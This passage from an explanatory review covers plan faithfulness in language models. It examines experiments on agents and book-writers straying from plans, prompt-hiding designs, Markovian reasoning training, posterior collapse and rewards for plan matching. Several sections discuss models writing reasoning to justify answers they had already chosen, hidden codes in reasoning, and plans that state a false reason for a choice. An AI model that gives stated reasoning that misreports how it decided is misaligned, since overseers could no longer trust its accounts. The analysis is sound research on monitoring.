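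Mehta and Datta also looked at 31 runs in which a judge model labeled the agent as eventually straying from its plan. The contrast first fell below 0.05 an average of 4.45 steps before the first departure. But the contrast tends to fall over time anyway, so it could easily drop before a departure without being related to it.

A separate experiment removed part of an agent's history. With its full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. When the agent kept only its instructions and the four most recent messages, success fell to 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and occasional reminders of the plan gave 24.7%. In these tasks, the plan couldn't replace the record of what the agent had already seen and done. The council's outline might be similarly inadequate if the bids dropped out of the model's context.

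### A plan for a whole book

Zierstek and colleagues, who work for the company that built the book-writing model, measured how well its chapters followed their plans over much longer texts. The first chapter scored 73.1% on average against its own plan, and the second 65.4%. Scores then fell unevenly to 50.8% for the last chapter they evaluated. The lowest score was 37.2%.

They attribute the first drop to the order of the stages, since the model plans the first chapter directly from the plan for the whole book but plans the later chapters only after writing the first. They suggest that the later decline occurs because the plan loses influence as the context grows.

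The plan's weaker influence may explain the lower adherence scores, but there are other possible causes. In the training data, each later chapter comes after its own plan, so the distance between a chapter and its plan doesn't have to increase as the book goes on. The increasing amount of earlier text might compete with the plan, or later plans might be harder to carry out because they conflict with something the model has already written. The averages for late chapters also include only the books that reached those chapters.

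Zierstek and colleagues then tested whether the model used the plan as they intended by measuring its attention across 128 generated books. Typically, about half of the attention from a chapter's words stayed within the chapter, and the rest went to earlier material, including the plan. The plan still received strong attention in later chapters, when the model could also draw on chapters it had already written. In one example, attention to the plan's "World rules" section rose sharply where the chapter described alliances and rivalries between factions, which is the kind of information that section contains.

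This evidence is observational, so it shows that information could flow from the plan to the chapter, but not that the chapter would have been different without the plan. The overall figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Planning material makes up about 43% of the tokens in a typical training example, so even attention spread evenly over the available text would often go to it. The "World rules" example is more specific, but the model may have attended to that section because it was already writing about factions.

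The researchers also trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks hidden states down into many features, only a few of which are active at any token. They searched its 82,944 features for ones linked to recurring elements of storytelling. They then changed each candidate feature's activity and measured the effect on the scores of two possible next words, such as "conflict" and "peace".

The feature with the clearest effect was active in passages that raised the stakes of a story. Removing it lowered the score of "conflict" relative to "peace" by 1.42 on average, which cuts the odds of "conflict" over "peace" to about a quarter. Averaged over all the word pairs tested, the effect was 0.85, and it went in the expected direction in 79% of cases. Other results were much weaker. A feature linked to secrets and uncanny clues had an average effect of 0.02, which went in the expected direction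 in only 44% of cases. The largest group of features, which seemed to reflect a general style of explaining the story, had about the same average effect, and it went in the expected direction in 53% of cases.

These interventions provide causal evidence that some features affect which word the model favours next. Because the researchers never changed the plan in these tests, they did not establish that the plan activates those features. A feature for high stakes could respond to the plan, the user's request, the previous paragraph or the conventions of the novels in the training data.

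An edit test could fill that gap. If "World rules" makes two factions allies, a researcher could make them enemies, keep the user's request and the rest of the plan the same, and have the model write the chapter again. The researcher could also leave the plan unchanged and block the chapter's attention to that section. If the factions remained allies in both cases, the heavy attention to "World rules" would not explain why the model wrote them that way.

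## Training and system designs that tie the text to its plan

Developers can try to train or design a system so that its text depends on its plan, rather than only testing for that dependence afterwards. They can hide the prompt from the part of the system that writes the text, reward the model when its output matches the plan, or have an ordinary program carry out the plan line by line. These methods secure different parts of plan faithfulness, and none secures all of it.

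### Hiding the prompt from the writer

The surest way to stop a text generator from bypassing the plan is to give it only the plan as input. Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan (2019) built such a system in *Step-by-Step* to turn small sets of facts into text. Given that John's birthplace is London and his employer is IBM, it might write "John, who was born in London, works for IBM." Even two facts allow 12 structures, depending on which fact comes first, the direction in which each is stated and whether they share a sentence.

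An ordinary program listed the possible plans for a set of facts and picked one with a formula based on how often human-written texts used each pattern. Every plan contained every fact exactly once. A neural network then wrote the text one sentence at a time, seeing only the plan for that sentence. (Narayan and colleagues' two-stage variant also had a separate writer, but that writer could still read the source documents.)

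Moryossef and colleagues compared this system with a network that went straight from facts to text. One of the researchers checked both systems' texts for 139 inputs containing 440 facts, without knowing which system had written each text. The planned texts omitted 6 facts, compared with 41 for the others, and repeated or invented facts 3 times, compared with 29. Crowdworkers rated the two systems about equally fluent.

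The writer didn't always follow its plan. On familiar kinds of topic, 98.9% of its sentences contained all the planned names, but on new kinds of topic only 66.7% did. Sentences with all the names always had them in the planned order. But a sentence can have the planned names in the planned order and still be wrong, as in one output about an astronaut, "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders".

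With this design, however, the writer couldn't use pronouns properly because it had no access to the previous sentence, and listing every plan was practical only for inputs of up to seven facts. For the council, the main problem would be that a four-line outline contains no prices. A writer given only the outline would have to omit or invent the prices, so the outline would need to include every figure the report would quote.

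### What a closed bypass path guarantees

In the earlier invented example, the clerk's hint affected the report both directly and through the outline. Suppose the writer no longer sees the prompt. With or without the hint, it recommends Bid A 60% of the time when the outline names A and 10% of the time when the outline names B. The natural direct effect is now zero, because Y(x, P(x\*)) and Y(x\*, P(x\*)) describe the same report. But the hint still raises the share of outlines that name Bid A from 20% to 90%, so it raises the probability that the report recommends A from 20% to 55%.

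Hiding the prompt therefore meets the production requirement for any choice that varies with the prompt, because the prompt can affect the report only through the outline. But the outline can still give the wrong reason for a choice, such as Bid A's lower price when the clerk's remark decided it.

It doesn't make the outline complete either. If the last line is "make a recommendation", the writer has to choose a bid without having seen any of them. It may choose based on a slight difference in how the outline describes them, or out of a habit such as favouring the first one listed. The councillor would see a confident recommendation with no indication of how the writer chose it.

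### Reasoning as the only input to the answer

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, applied the same idea to written reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short piece of reasoning about a question, removed the question, and had the same model answer from the reasoning alone. The reward compared the trained model with an untrained copy that wrote its own reasoning:

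reward = ln p(correct answer | reasoning) − ln p₀(correct answer | untrained copy's reasoning)

They trained a second version in the same way but let it keep the question. The table shows how often each version answered correctly.

| Task | Question removed | Question kept |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 42.3% | 43.3% |
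| Harder word problems (GSM8K) | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Broad exam questions (MMLU) | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Average | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The average drop was 3.6 points, but on the exam questions it was 13.2. The 150-token limit on reasoning for that task may have been too low to include everything that mattered in the question.

Removing the question made the model depend more on its reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues deleted, altered or cut off parts of the reasoning, the version without the question lost an average of 8.9 more points of accuracy than the version with it, and 25 more on school science. Addition was the exception, probably because both versions needed nearly every digit.

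Viteri and colleagues said that their design makes the reasoning sufficient for the answer, but not a record of how the model reached it. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning to fit it. They thought this unlikely because the question is often too hard to answer at once, and because training penalised unusual text that might hide a code. To check for hidden codes, they gave Llama's reasoning on the harder word problems to other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, and it helped those models predict the answers too.

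That check doesn't rule out reasoning written to justify an answer, since a good justification would also help other models. The argument from difficulty is convincing for adding 15 numbers but less so for multiple-choice questions, where "the answer is B" would be enough to convey the answer. The same problem applies to the council's choice, because the writer needs only "recommend Bid A" in the outline, whether the model chose A after comparing the bids or favoured it from the start.

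*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) describes a system that prevents the text from bypassing the plan, but the plan is no longer readable. A planner computes a series of vectors from the question, and a separate decoder turns them into text without seeing the question or the earlier text. The planner continues from its own vectors rather than from the decoded text, so editing one passage wouldn't change the next. A reader would need probes or similar tools to find out what the vectors contain.

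### Why a model may ignore its plan

Most systems leave the prompt visible, which avoids these drawbacks but doesn't force the model to use the plan. Research on an older kind of text model suggests that the model may ignore it.

Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, trained one network to compress a sentence into a vector and another, the decoder, to reconstruct the sentence from that vector and the words so far. They hoped that the vector would capture general features such as topic and style. Training minimised the sum of two costs:

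total cost = cost of predicting the words + cost of the information in the vector

In nearly all ordinary training runs, the second loss term fell to zero. The vector carried no information and the decoder ignored it, a failure now called *posterior collapse*. The decoder could already predict each word quite well from the preceding words, so training did little to make it use the vector.

Bowman and colleagues got the decoder to use the latent vector by starting training with a smaller penalty on the information in the vector and by hiding some of the preceding words from the decoder.

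| Preceding words | Total cost without a vector | Total cost with a vector | Part due to information in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| All hidden | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The vector became useful only when the decoder had lost its other source of information, and the predictions were then much worse overall.

*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains the collapse in terms of message length. To send a sentence to someone who has a copy of the decoder, one could send the vector first and then whatever else the decoder needs to recover the words, or skip the vector. If the decoder predicts the words equally well without the vector, sending it only lengthens the message, so the model learns to leave it out.

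The problem is worse for a model that already writes well. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) tried to add a variable to Qwen2.5 models that would represent the strategy behind each solution, such as which sorting algorithm to use. The models could already produce the full range of solutions without it, so ignoring it was optimal from the start. Standard training left the variable unused or unrelated to strategy, even though simple probes could read the strategies from the models' hidden states. The variable began to track the strategies when training gave more weight to tokens that the original model predicted poorly, which tend to occur where a solution branches. The method was tested only on artificial tasks with known strategies.

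Unlike these variables, an outline carries no extra penalty for being used once the model has written it, so training does not push the model to ignore it. But the benefit of using it may be small. The outline can reduce the average loss in predicting the recommendation by at most I(Y; P | X), the plan's share of the uncertainty in the earlier calculation.

If many training examples are close calls, the outline settles a choice that the prompt leaves open, so the model should learn to use the outline. If the better bid is always obvious from the prompt, there is no gain, because the prompt and the outline agree in every example and training doesn't show the model which one to follow when they conflict.

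### Rewarding a match

Wang and Zhang wanted to stop their models from writing a sensible analysis of a maths problem and then ignoring it. Their models first write a *preplan*, a paragraph on what kind of problem it is, which tools might help and what could go wrong. They then write a numbered plan and the solution. For the equation 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0, a good preplan would suggest factoring and warn that each factor gives a family of solutions.

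They first trained the models on examples and then used reinforcement learning with a reward in four parts:

- A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.5 if a judge model finds the approach nearly right.
- A plan that follows its preplan earns up to 0.1, according to a judge model's rating from 1 to 5.
- The right format earns 0.3.
- A preplan that starts solving the problem loses up to 0.4. Signs of this include phrases such as "simplifies to" and too many equals signs.

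The penalty is there because a model could otherwise put its derivation in the preplan, and the plan would match it trivially.

The judge sees only the question, the preplan and the plan. To give the top rating, it has to decide whether the plan would have been different if the preplan had suggested another approach. This is the right question for testing whether the preplan produced the plan, but the judge can only guess at the answer because it has no plan written from a different preplan to compare.

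A reward of this kind can make two texts match without making one depend on the other. Suppose a problem has two good methods, one of which is factoring, and the model picks one at random for the preplan and again for the plan. The two match half the time. Training can raise this to 100% by teaching the model to take the method from the preplan, or by teaching it to use factoring every time. The judge would give both models the same ratings, but the second model's plan needn't depend on its preplan. Somov and colleagues' preference training had a similar result on fact-checking. Verdicts came to match the model's own checklists much more often, but followed edited checklists no more than before.

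Wang and Zhang tested whether the trained model's plan and solution depend on the preplan by changing the preplan and letting the model write the rest. They shuffled its sentences, replaced the preplan with generic text that had no real content, or used one from a different problem. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the most common of 16 answers is used for each problem.

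| Model | Before training | Own preplan | Shuffled | Generic | From another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 94.2% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 80.2% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 87.0% | 88.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% | 59.4% | 37.0% |

Wang and Zhang concluded that the models use the preplan, since an unrelated one would do no harm if they ignored it. The generic text had only a small effect, and they took this as evidence that the content of the wrong preplan caused the harm, not the replacement itself.

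The swaps show that the preplan's text can affect the solution, but even a preplan that the model hardly needs can mislead it. Qwen3-4B is highly susceptible to its preplan, yet it lost only 3 points with the generic text and had solved 96% of the problems before it learned to write preplans.

Llama3.1-8B seems to rely on its preplan more, since replacing the preplan with generic text lowered its score by 6.4 points. However, shuffling the preplan's sentences lowered the score by 8 points, so keeping the content in the wrong order was no better than removing it. That is hard to reconcile with Wang and Zhang's view that the models respond to what the preplan conveys rather than to its order.

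They also credited the adherence reward with producing this dependence, but they ran the swaps only on fully trained models. A model trained without that reward might have been just as easy to mislead. (The reward may still have improved accuracy. Without it and the penalty for solving too early, Qwen3-4B solved 14 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME competition, compared with 19 for the full method.)

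Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model followed the wrong preplan or was confused by it. A better test would swap in a preplan that suggests a different but workable method for the same problem. The researcher could then check whether the plan adopts that method.

Even if a reward of this kind worked, it would address only production. It wouldn't check whether the preplan gives the real reason for choosing a method, or whether the solution includes important choices that the plan leaves out.

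### Letting a program run the plan

Developers can also take the order of the steps out of the model's hands. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compares agents that simply have their plan in the prompt with agents whose plan a program carries out. Each agent first declares one of four ways of working:

- *Predefined*: write all the steps, then carry them out without changes.
- *Sequential*: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the rest.
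- *Hierarchical*: split the task into smaller goals and hand them to separate workers.
- *Search*: write several alternative plans, try each from a fresh start and let a judge model pick the best attempt.

When the plan was only in the prompt, the agents passed the strict order test described earlier in about a quarter of runs on ALFWorld's household tasks. Depending on the model, they passed in 12.1% to 25.4% of runs on software bugs and 42.2% to 67.9% of runs on WebArena's websites. On WebArena too, the agents followed longer plans less often. DeepSeek-V4 followed 68.7% of plans with four or five steps but 24.7% of those with more than ten.

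These percentages are rough because the program that checked the order agreed only modestly with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35), so it is often unclear whether an agent has followed its plan.

Running the plan with a program raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 48% to as much as 92%:

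| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48.0% |
| Program, predefined | 55.6% |
| Program, sequential | 63.3% |
| Program, hierarchical | 84.0% |
| Program, search | 91.8% |
| Program, way of working declared by the agent | 72.1% |

Keeping steps in order isn't the main reason for this large improvement. The best result comes from search, whose plans are alternatives with no order to keep. The predefined method, which is closest to writing an outline and sticking to it, gained the least. Search also gets about three attempts at each task, but the extra attempts explain only part of its lead. Three runs without a plan, with the same judge picking the best, completed 52.6% of tasks.

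The agents' declarations also revealed little about the tasks. Shuffling them among the tasks would have left the success rate about the same, so an agent that declares "hierarchical" hasn't necessarily recognised that its task needs splitting up.

When a program controls execution, the steps always start in the planned order, so the researchers didn't need to measure order (this doesn't apply to search). The model may still fail to finish them. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step in 58.7% of tasks with predefined plans and 37.1% with hierarchical plans, because it often reached its limit on actions.

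Making a model follow a plan's steps in order doesn't ensure that the plan determines the choices within each step. In the council example, a program could take the outline one line at a time and ask the model to write each section. The outline would then determine that the price comparison comes before the track records. But if the last line is "make a recommendation", the program ensures only that a recommendation comes last, not which bid it favours or why. Even if the line names Bid A, the model can still see the bids and the clerk's remark while it writes that section, and may recommend Bid B.

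The program could insert the recommendation directly, much as Somov and colleagues' software tool calculated the answer from the checklist. It could also control what the model sees at each step, for example by giving it the prices for the price comparison but not the clerk's remark. The remark could then reach that section only through the outline, or through earlier sections if the model can see them.
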